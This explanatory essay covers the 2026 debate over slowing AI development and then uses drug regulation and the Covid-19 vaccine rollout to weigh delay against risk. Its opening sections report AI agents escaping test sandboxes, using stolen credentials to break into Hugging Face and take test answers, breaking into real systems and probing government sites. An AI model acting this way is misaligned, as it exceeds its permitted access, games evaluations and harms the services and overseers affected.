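# Whether to slow AI development, and when faster science is worth the risk

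## What does it mean to slow AI down, and who is asking for it?

Slowing AI development means AI systems gain new abilities later than they would if their developers went as fast as they could. Societies have held back other technologies through laws, funding rules or agreements among researchers, and have sped up some, such as the Covid-19 vaccines. In 2026, the pace of AI became a public dispute between industry and government. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who run two of the companies that build the most capable systems, both said the field needed to slow down. President Donald Trump rejected the idea. The dispute continues in December 2026, and it is hard to follow partly because people use "slowdown" for measures that have little in common.

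A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It first learns from vast quantities of data, in a stage called pretraining, and then by trial and error, in a stage called reinforcement learning, which rewards results that score well. Both stages use compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. It can fail in mundane ways. For example, a model rewarded for passing a test may learn to cheat on it. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which speeds up further progress. An early form already exists. In June 2026, Anthropic published research arguing that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code going into its codebase, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,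 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Writing code is only one part of research, though.

### Ban, pause, pacing and release delay

A ban is a stop with no end date, lifted only if stated conditions are met. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the best-known proposal for one, a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reported in its newsletter that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates. The proposal does not cover weaker AI or specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

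In a pause, developers temporarily stop making frontier models more capable. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Some people now want a much bigger pause. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that AI research and development should stop as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown, and should resume only if the talks fail.

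Pacing lets AI capabilities advance, but more slowly than developers could manage. People who endorse it can still disagree about whether anyone should stop training models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm it, but that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A sequel two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. A two-year halt would count as pacing under that definition, but presumably not under Amodei's.

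A release delay keeps a finished model from customers but need not slow research. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily, along with another model, for coding and other internal work, so a model nobody outside can buy may still help to build the next one. This was not a safety delay, since Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). OpenAI did cite safety when it decided on 28 September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

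Proposals also differ in whether they slow research or use. Limits on research change when a capability first exists, while limits on use change who gets it and when. The Trump administration has limited use. In the summer of 2026, as Nolan reported, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI postpone the general launch of GPT-5.6 and offer the model in tiers with limited access. OpenAI slowed research instead in September, when it stopped training its newest models but kept ChatGPT running as usual. The loss from slowing research is harder to see and much harder to measure, because it postpones tools that nobody has yet, whereas slowing use keeps a working tool from people who could have it today.

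### From open letters to the White House

Calls to slow AI down used to come mainly from sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. By the end of July 2026, co-founders and chief scientists of the leading AI companies were increasingly making them too, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

An accident that OpenAI disclosed in July contributed a lot to this. Two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. The models took the answers to the cybersecurity test they were being given. They also got into four other services, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not named them.

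On 28 July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. Their one request is that the US government support international work on the technology and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

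The statement asks for a way to slow AI development, but does not ask anyone to use it yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. Dean Ball, who signed and who leads OpenAI's work on "strategic futures", said he did not know whether or when slowing development would be necessary, but that having no plan to do so would be negligent. This limited request made the statement easy to sign, but some people think it also made the statement too weak. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that regards advanced AI as likely to be fatal, said the statement understated the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

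Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The signers were senior but made up only about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that Mowshowitz reproduced, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn. Elon Musk's xAI was absent. A week later the number of signers had passed 1,300, according to a congressman's statement of support, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026).

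In September the request escalated to calls for an immediate slowdown. In a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories on 4 September to agree immediately on a common pace. A few days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

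In his first essay, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face break-in could recur with far stronger systems. AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reports that Musk answered "Dario is right" and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) describes this as three chief executives calling for a global slowdown. That description is fair, and Altman also said he would commit to outside oversight of the kind Amodei proposed. But nobody named a speed, and agreeing that the frontier needs pacing does not commit a company to any particular delay.

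President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown almost immediately. He said the warnings were exaggerated and that "negative forces" were making claims about things that would not happen, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quoted him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) attributed his refusal to rivalry with China and to a belief among his allies that the warnings were overblown or self-serving.

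The government set up a voluntary security review of advanced models in early August. In November, Amodei wrote that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended steps like inviting in outside evaluators, as Anthropic had done. Such inspections do not limit how fast models improve.

### What the companies have done

OpenAI moved first, saying on 7 August that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, the top tier of its own risk scale, and that it was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement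 learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued.

Anthropic then revealed a pause of its own. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported on 30 July that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during security tests, and the UK AI Security Institute reported a further case on 4 August. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes a narrower pause, in which Anthropic switched off the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for those models for several weeks and stopped some security tests. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September.

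OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 25 September the company announced that it had stopped training its latest models, evaluating them and running them with tools. Five days earlier, one of its AI agents had got around the network restrictions of a test environment. Agents had also gone into government websites without authorisation, Beaumont reported. ChatGPT and the service that lets outside programmers use OpenAI's models were unaffected, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that it was the second such halt in three months. According to Beaumont, OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

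These pauses all followed an incident or a worrying test result, but Anthropic says its step in November did not. It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. As an experiment, the company also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

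Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14 days. He compared them to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop. The two men are using different standards of comparison, since six weeks is long relative to one company's lead over another but very short relative to the "many years" that Lifland thinks it would take to make the risk very small. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a more practical complaint to Nolan in September, that each company was deciding for itself when to slow down. He said the field needed a pace that outsiders could predict and verify.

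### What the speakers stand to gain

The executives who ask for a slower pace have a lot of money at stake. In August, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to Kahn (2026). By early September, Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations around a trillion dollars. Anthropic went public less than two weeks before Amodei published his November essay.

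It is not clear whether these interests favor a slowdown. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival with a better model, and on that view the pauses were costly and deserve some credit. A slowdown that binds everyone would tend to preserve the existing order among companies, and Amodei himself presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company may also have less to lose from a pause when it is already short of resources. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that around the time Altman was discussing a joint voluntary pause with his staff, OpenAI was so short of compute that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Altman may still have been sincere, but outsiders cannot learn much about his motives from his interest in a pause.

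Anthropic argues that staying at the frontier of AI development lets it influence competitors to adopt safer practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example also pushes them to race.

Self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, however. Coxon left the industry, and Lifland and Häggström, who write from outside the companies, want far more slowing than any chief executive has offered. Even a self-serving warning can be correct, so one still has to examine the argument itself.

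Amodei's September essay contains one of the better arguments against his own proposal. He wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as he expects, every year of delay will put other families in that position. But going too fast could kill more people than any delay would if AI is as dangerous as he fears. New vaccines and risky lines of research raise the same question of when the benefits of a slower pace outweigh the harms.

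## How can the cost of a delay be weighed against the risk it removes?

Drug regulators weigh speed against safety every time a company asks to sell a new medicine, and economists have spent more than fifty years arguing about how well they do it. The basic test is simple. Waiting pays when

fall in the probability of harm × size of the harm > benefit lost per month × months waited.

The cost of a delay can be weighed against the risk it removes only if both are measured in the same unit, such as deaths. The cost is the benefits lost because a technology arrives later, including the lives it would have saved.

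Suppose a company invents a heart drug that would prevent 1,200 deaths a year, or 100 a month. There is a 5% chance that it has a hidden side effect. If it does, the drug will kill 20,000 more people than it saves before doctors notice and the regulator withdraws it. If the side effect exists, a further trial would have a 50% chance of revealing it within three months and an 80% chance within a year.

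After three months of testing, the chance of unknowingly approving a dangerous drug falls from 5% to 2.5%. That avoids 500 expected deaths (2.5% of 20,000) and costs 300, so the trial is worth running. A full year cuts the chance to 1%, which avoids 800 expected deaths but costs 1,200. The year-long trial is therefore worse than no trial at all, even though the three-month trial is better than none. The last nine months cost 900 lives and save 300. In general, another month of testing is worthwhile here only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than half a percentage point, since 0.5% of 20,000 is 100. (These sums slightly overstate the cost of waiting, because if the drug is dangerous the delay deprives nobody of a good medicine.)

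The answer depends heavily on the 5% chance of a side effect, which in real life would be a guess. If the chance were 1%, even the three-month trial would lead to more deaths than it prevented. At 20%, the full year would be the better choice. So two people can agree on the ethics and the arithmetic and still disagree about whether to wait, because their guesses differ.

A delay also has to reduce the risk. If the regulator set the application aside for a year without reviewing it, the drug would be just as dangerous afterwards, and 1,200 people would have died in the meantime.

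### Two errors, one of them hard to see

A regulator makes what statisticians call a Type I error when it approves a harmful or useless product, and a Type II error when it rejects or delays a good one. For a trial of a given size, reducing the chance of one error raises the chance of the other. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could eliminate Type I errors by rejecting every drug.

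When a regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims are often identifiable because they took it and fell ill. But a patient who dies of heart disease while a good drug awaits approval looks like any other heart patient, and the family has no reason to blame the regulator. Alex Tabarrok, an economist and longstanding critic of the FDA, wrote in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that these patients lie in an "invisible graveyard", and that the agency therefore has an incentive to delay.

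Congress's treatment of the FDA offers some evidence for this. *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman's 1977 account of the dispute over drug regulation, quotes FDA commissioner Schmidt as saying that hearings to criticise an approval had been too frequent to count. The agency could not find one hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug. Pressure also came from the drug industry. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told the Senate that the industry's influence was a thousand times greater than that of consumer groups.

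### The drug lag

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe, Congress tightened the law on new drugs. Manufacturers now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA no longer had a deadline for its decision. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to measure what patients lost as a result.

New chemical entities fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. These are drugs with a single chemical formula that nobody had sold before. To check whether the 1962 law was responsible, Peltzman fitted a model to the years before it, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole decline to the law.

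Peltzman tested whether the drugs lost to the 1962 law would have been useless. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before the law, doctors would have stopped prescribing the new drugs after some experience with them. But the new drugs of 1960–62 averaged 8.3% of their markets both one year and four years after launch. He concluded that the law had prevented very little waste, and put the net loss to patients at roughly $330–400 million a year, equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions. He thought his data would have looked much the same if Congress had set an arbitrary quota on new drugs.

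Critics first challenged the count of new chemical entities. Green and Moore, in *Winter's Discontent*, objected that any slight change to a molecule qualifies as one. They cited an FDA official's analysis in which important therapeutic advances fell only from 6.86 a year before the new rules to 5.7 after, a drop of 17%, compared with 61% for new chemical entities as a whole. If the analysis is right, the law did much better than a quota would have. Peltzman replied that the FDA's criteria for importance were highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of its list did show a statistically significant shift.

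At a hostile Senate hearing in 1973, questioners told Peltzman that sales do not show whether a drug works, which seems the more serious objection. A doctor who prescribes a useless drug for an illness that usually clears up will see most patients recover and will keep prescribing it. Peltzman did check his results against expert opinion. Reviewers for the American Medical Association doubted the effectiveness or value of 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 but only 9 of 94 from 1964–70. This looks like an improvement, though Peltzman calculated that the money wasted on the earlier drugs was small compared with the benefits of the rest. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a later reply, argues that without the FDA to judge trials, cheap, poor ones would drive out expensive, good ones. If so, doctors in the unregulated market Peltzman preferred would have had fewer good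 trials to learn from.

His 1973 paper also leaves out safety, which is half of the test. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, came closer to covering both halves by comparing the United States with Britain, which had approved many drugs that Americans could not get. Critics called this gap the drug lag. Wardell concluded that Britain had gained from having effective drugs sooner and had suffered little extra harm. According to Seidman, the FDA first denied that Americans were missing anything but had retracted this by 1974. One of the missing drugs, practolol, illustrates both the harm of delaying a useful drug and the harm of approving a dangerous one. Some heart patients with asthma could take it when they could not tolerate the American alternative, but its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s because it had damaged some British patients' eyes.

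Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire more reviewers. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that the resulting faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. As an extreme upper bound, drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of about 56,000 years of life. This is strong evidence against making applications wait for a reviewer, but much weaker evidence for shortening trials, because trials, unlike time in a queue, produce information about the drug.

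### How much proof to ask for

The FDA conventionally accepts a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass its trial. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the figure that would minimise the total expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer they got 23.9–27.8%, roughly ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they got 1.2–1.5%, so the usual standard is too lax for that disease.

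In the earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo derived such numbers by rating harm per patient on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They set the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07, the score for a typical treatment's side effects. They set the harm of rejecting a good drug at the severity of the disease, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They also counted the harm done during the trial, since each extra participant delays a good drug for everyone else. The best trial had 1,027 patients in each group for a pancreatic cancer drug and 2,414 for a prostate cancer drug. Very sick patients should therefore get a decision sooner, as well as on weaker evidence.

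The 2015 model's result depends heavily on its assumption that half of the drugs entering these trials work. If only one in ten did, about seven in ten of the drugs that passed at the pancreatic cancer threshold would be useless, and the model's recommended threshold would be stricter. Still, it is hard to see why one threshold should be right for every disease. The FDA has become more open to methods that combine trial results with outside evidence. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the agency's draft guidance on these methods requires more scrutiny of a trial's design in advance in return for the flexibility.

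### When it pays to keep a choice open

So far the regulator has known what a delay would achieve on average. If new information could change the decision, the regulator has another reason to wait. This is option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) introduced a version of the idea for decisions such as whether to develop wild land, and the French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

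Suppose a government is deciding whether to build a dam that would flood a valley. There is a 70% chance that the valley is ordinary and the dam is worth $60 million, and a 30% chance that the valley contains something precious and flooding it means a net loss of $80 million. Building now is worth $18 million on average (42 minus 24), so it would pass a simple cost-benefit test. Now suppose a one-year survey would show which kind of valley it is, and the delay would cost $5 million in lost electricity. The government would then build only if the valley was ordinary, for an average gain of $38.5 million (70% of 55). Waiting is better by $20.5 million on average, even though building now would also pay off on average.

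According to an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, this reasoning requires uncertainty, a decision that cannot be undone, and a chance to learn. If engineers could cheaply remove the dam and restore the valley, the government might as well start building. It would also have no reason to wait if no survey could settle the matter, since waiting would only lose the electricity the dam would have generated.

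The value of a delay also depends on how people learn about the risk. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stresses that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. Some drug side effects are so rare that they show up only after many thousands of people have taken the drug, so a longer wait before any release teaches little about them. A limited release may be better. People on both sides of the drug lag dispute suggested something like this. Wardell wanted to rely more on monitoring drugs after release. Green and Moore thought Peltzman's study worthless, but said that even if he were right, the remedy would be to sell promising drugs early with warnings and make the producers liable for injuries.

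Option value does not always favor caution, because waiting can also cause irreversible losses. A regulator can withdraw a drug after approving it, but it cannot bring back the patients who died before approval. The case for waiting is strongest when a mistake made by going ahead would be permanent and the loss from delay is small or easy to make up later.

### The precautionary principle

Many people would rather have a rule than a calculation, especially when the probabilities are guesses. One such rule is the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. A weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This is consistent with the test above, in which a 5% chance of disaster counts even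 without proof that the danger is real.

Strong forms of the precautionary principle say that the proponents of an activity should bear the burden of proof. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists took this position in the 1998 Wingspread Statement. On the strictest reading, nobody may go ahead with an activity until they have shown that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle is paralysing, because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Approving the heart drug might kill 20,000 people, so the principle rules that out. Withholding it will let 100 people a month die, so the principle rules that out too. Sunstein thought the principle seems to favour one option only because people notice some risks and overlook others, which was also Tabarrok's complaint.

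Defenders of the precautionary principle have replied by narrowing it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case only when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain beyond the safe option, and face a realistic threat of catastrophe from the alternatives. In 2014 the philosopher Daniel Steel answered the charge of paralysis by arguing that no version of the principle can justify a precaution it also forbids, so people have to pick a version that leaves some course of action open.

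These replies work, but they involve large concessions. The heart drug fails Gardiner's conditions because people care very much about saving 1,200 lives a year, and most medicines would fail them too. Sunstein, for his part, accepted a special rule for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. The remaining dispute is over how often people are that ignorant of the probabilities, and whether the benefits they would forgo are that unimportant.

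### Benefits postponed and benefits lost

If the heart drug arrives three months late, 300 people die who would have lived, but later patients still get the drug. If the company abandons it because testing is too expensive, 1,200 more people die each year until someone invents a substitute. Some of Peltzman's missing drugs were abandoned rather than delayed, which is one reason why counting the months of delay can understate the harm a rule does.

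The philosopher Toby Ord asked what happens when progress as a whole arrives early or late. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he imagines moving science, technology, the economy and moral norms all forward by one year. He draws the quality of life as a curve over time and treats the area under it as the value of the future, a framework he develops more fully in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Humanity will not last forever, so even if life keeps improving, whether it is good to bring everything forward depends on what ends humanity.

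Suppose a civilisation lasts ten years, with a quality of life worth 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and so on up to 10, for a total of 55. Now suppose it starts at the second year's level. If an asteroid will destroy it on a fixed date, it still gets ten years, worth 2 to 11, and the total rises to 65. If it will instead destroy itself with a technology it discovers after reaching level 10, the discovery also comes a year earlier. It then loses the first year and keeps the other nine, worth 2 to 10, so the total falls to 54.

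A delay does the reverse. If the civilisation spends an extra year at level 1, its total falls to 46 in the asteroid case and rises to 56 in the other case. The gain is small because the extra year changes only the date. If people used that year to make the dangerous technology less likely to kill them, the gain could be far larger, and would depend on how much each month of waiting reduces the risk.

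An economist who values the present more than the future might still want faster progress in the second case, since the good years come sooner. Ord finds this troubling because it takes from the people at the end to benefit the people now. But his totals are the same whoever benefits. Someone who dies the year before a cure arrives gets nothing from an extra year of civilisation later, and may reasonably object to the trade.

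Ord objects that the usual case for progress relies on the historical record of improving lives, which would look the same under either kind of ending. He does not argue that faster progress is bad or take a position on which ending is more likely.

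## Why was speed worth it for the Covid-19 vaccines?

Scientists in China released the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. On 8 December, 332 days later, a nurse in Coventry gave the first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine outside a trial. Developing a vaccine typically takes a decade or more, according to *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026).

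The developers of the Covid-19 vaccines mostly didn't skip testing, though their speed led many people to assume they had. Companies and governments saved time by paying for things before they knew whether they would need them, so a failed vaccine would have wasted a lot of money but killed few people, if any. Speed was worth it under the cost-of-delay test because each month of waiting would have led to a great many deaths, while hurrying added little risk.

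### How the developers saved time

Researchers had done much of the work before 2020. They had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, so they already knew that a vaccine should target the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. They also had a new way of making vaccines. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that the recipient's cells use to make the protein, so a company can design one as soon as it has the virus's genetic sequence. Moderna, an American biotechnology company, settled its design two days after the genome was published.

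Raw mRNA breaks down quickly and provokes the immune system. *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*, a position paper by German and Austrian allergy societies, describes the ways earlier researchers had found around both problems. Tiny fat particles protect the mRNA and help it into cells, and a chemical change to one of its building blocks reduces the immune reaction. Still, no regulator had licensed an mRNA drug or vaccine for people before the pandemic, so there was real doubt about whether the method would work.

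Developers normally test a vaccine in three phases. In phase 1 they check safety and dose in a few dozen people, in phase 2 they look at immune responses in hundreds, and in phase 3 they give the vaccine to thousands to test whether it prevents disease. Between phases a company analyses its results, raises money and seeks permission to continue, which can take years. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech instead wrote a single protocol for all three phases. Their study began on 29 April 2020, according to *Vaccine Development against COVID-19*, and the large final stage, which combined phases 2 and 3, began in July.

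Governments removed most of the financial reason to wait. Operation Warp Speed, a US programme launched in May 2020, backed several vaccines at once and paid companies to manufacture doses while the trials were still running. Pfizer took no development money from it, but in July the US government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine was authorised. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that such advance purchases totalled $42.7 billion worldwide, more than half of the $79.4 billion cost of the first year of vaccination. Some of these investments failed. The first version of a vaccine from Sanofi and GSK produced a weak response in older people, and the companies had to reformulate it.

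Regulators also used rolling reviews, reading each part of an application as the company finished it. The European Medicines Agency began reading Pfizer's laboratory data in October 2020, a month before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Britain authorised it on 2 December and the United States on 11 December.

Developers mainly shortened the time they spent watching for side effects. US regulators usually want about six months of safety data before licensing a vaccine. Pfizer's emergency authorisation was based on a median of two months, and full approval followed in August 2021. Moderna also began its first human trial before completing the usual animal tests, which Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith (2020), in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, described as giving up a margin of safety. Once the vaccines were authorised, the companies offered them to volunteers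 who had received a placebo. Withholding the vaccines would have been hard to justify ethically, but *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points out that the offer made a long-term blinded comparison impossible.

### What the Pfizer trial found

According to *From Bench to the Clinic*, Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled 43,548 people aged 16 and over at 152 sites. Half received two doses of the vaccine three weeks apart and half received a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the staff observing them knew who had received which. The researchers counted cases of Covid-19 that began at least a week after the second dose.

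*Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* reports 8 cases of Covid-19 among 17,411 vaccinated people and 162 among 17,511 people given a placebo. The risk was therefore 0.046% with the vaccine and 0.93% without it, a reduction of 95%. The 95% confidence interval for that reduction was 90.3% to 97.6%, so chance could not plausibly explain the result.

A trial like this ends when enough people have fallen ill. *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines* discusses some researchers' fear in mid-2020 that lockdowns would suppress the virus so well that the trials would take much longer. Instead, infections surged that autumn, and Pfizer had its final result in under four months. The severity of the pandemic shortened the trial as well as making delay more harmful.

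Four more months of follow-up probably wouldn't have made the vaccine much safer. About 21,700 people received it in the trial. If none of them had a particular side effect, statisticians could be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one person in 7,000. Following the same people for longer might have revealed late harms, but hardly any rarer ones. mRNA vaccines occasionally cause heart inflammation, mostly in young men, but this was detected only after millions of people had been vaccinated.

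Six people died during the trial, two of them in the vaccine group, and the investigators attributed none of the deaths to the injections. Six deaths are too few to show how many lives the vaccine would save, so all the estimates of lives saved come from outside the trial.

### How many deaths did the vaccines prevent?

The best-known estimate of how many deaths the vaccines prevented comes from Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*. They fitted a model of the epidemic to 185 countries and territories, leaving out China, then ran it again without vaccines. They estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021 based on officially reported Covid deaths, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year.

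In 2025, John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues estimated that the vaccines had saved about 2.5 million lives, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4.0 million (HealthDay, 2025). About 90% of those saved were 60 or older. Their estimate covers nearly four years, up to October 2024, so the disagreement is even larger than it looks.

Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths, and two features of their method explain only part of that total. They counted people who escaped infection because others were vaccinated, which simpler methods miss, but direct protection of the vaccinated accounts for 15.5 million of the deaths prevented. They also used excess deaths to allow for poor death records. This matters a great deal in low-income countries, where it raises the estimate from about 20,000 to 180,000, but the global total is still 14.4 million with reported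 deaths alone.

A bigger reason is probably that the groups made different assumptions about what would have happened without vaccines. Watson and colleagues assumed that the virus would have had the same opportunities to spread as it really did. Britain, for example, lifted its restrictions in 2021 because most adults were vaccinated, but in the model it lifts them even without vaccines. This is why the model estimates that vaccines prevented 8 million deaths in high-income countries in one year, when those countries had suffered about 2.5 million excess deaths in the whole pandemic up to then. In reality, governments without a vaccine would have kept some restrictions, and frightened people would have stayed at home. Fewer people would have died than in the model, but lockdowns would have lasted longer. So some of the benefit that Watson and colleagues count as lives saved was really an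 earlier end to restrictions.

The other likely reason is that Watson and colleagues thought the virus was deadlier than Ioannidis did. They calculated that 31.4 million people would have died in that year without vaccines, or about one in 200 of the population they modelled. For that many to die, nearly everyone would have had to catch the virus and one in 200 of them die from it, unless many people caught it twice or the virus was deadlier than that. Ioannidis has argued since 2020 that the virus killed a smaller share of the infected than most epidemiologists believed, which would mean vaccines had fewer deaths to prevent.

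Other estimates fall in between. Benjamin and colleagues cite one of 4.1 million, which relied on reported cases. CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* covers a study that used deaths from all causes in 141 countries. If the vaccines saved 2.4 million people in eight months, a total of 2.5 million over almost four years looks too low. But 19.8 million looks too high as a prediction of what would really have happened without them. The vaccines may well have saved several million people in the first year, though nobody can check this directly.

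### What one month would have cost

These totals compare the vaccines with no vaccines at all. Measuring the value of speed requires a comparison with the same vaccines arriving later. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison, but with an earlier rollout, using a version of Watson's model. It estimated that 8.33 million fewer people would have died by the end of 2021 if every country had started vaccinating 232 days earlier and continued at its actual pace, or about 1.08 million fewer deaths for each 30 days.

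If an earlier vaccine had led governments to lift restrictions earlier, the figure would fall to 5.76 million, or about 745,000 per 30 days. Sceptics could instead use Ioannidis's total, which is about an eighth of Watson's. Reducing 1.08 million in the same proportion gives roughly 136,000.

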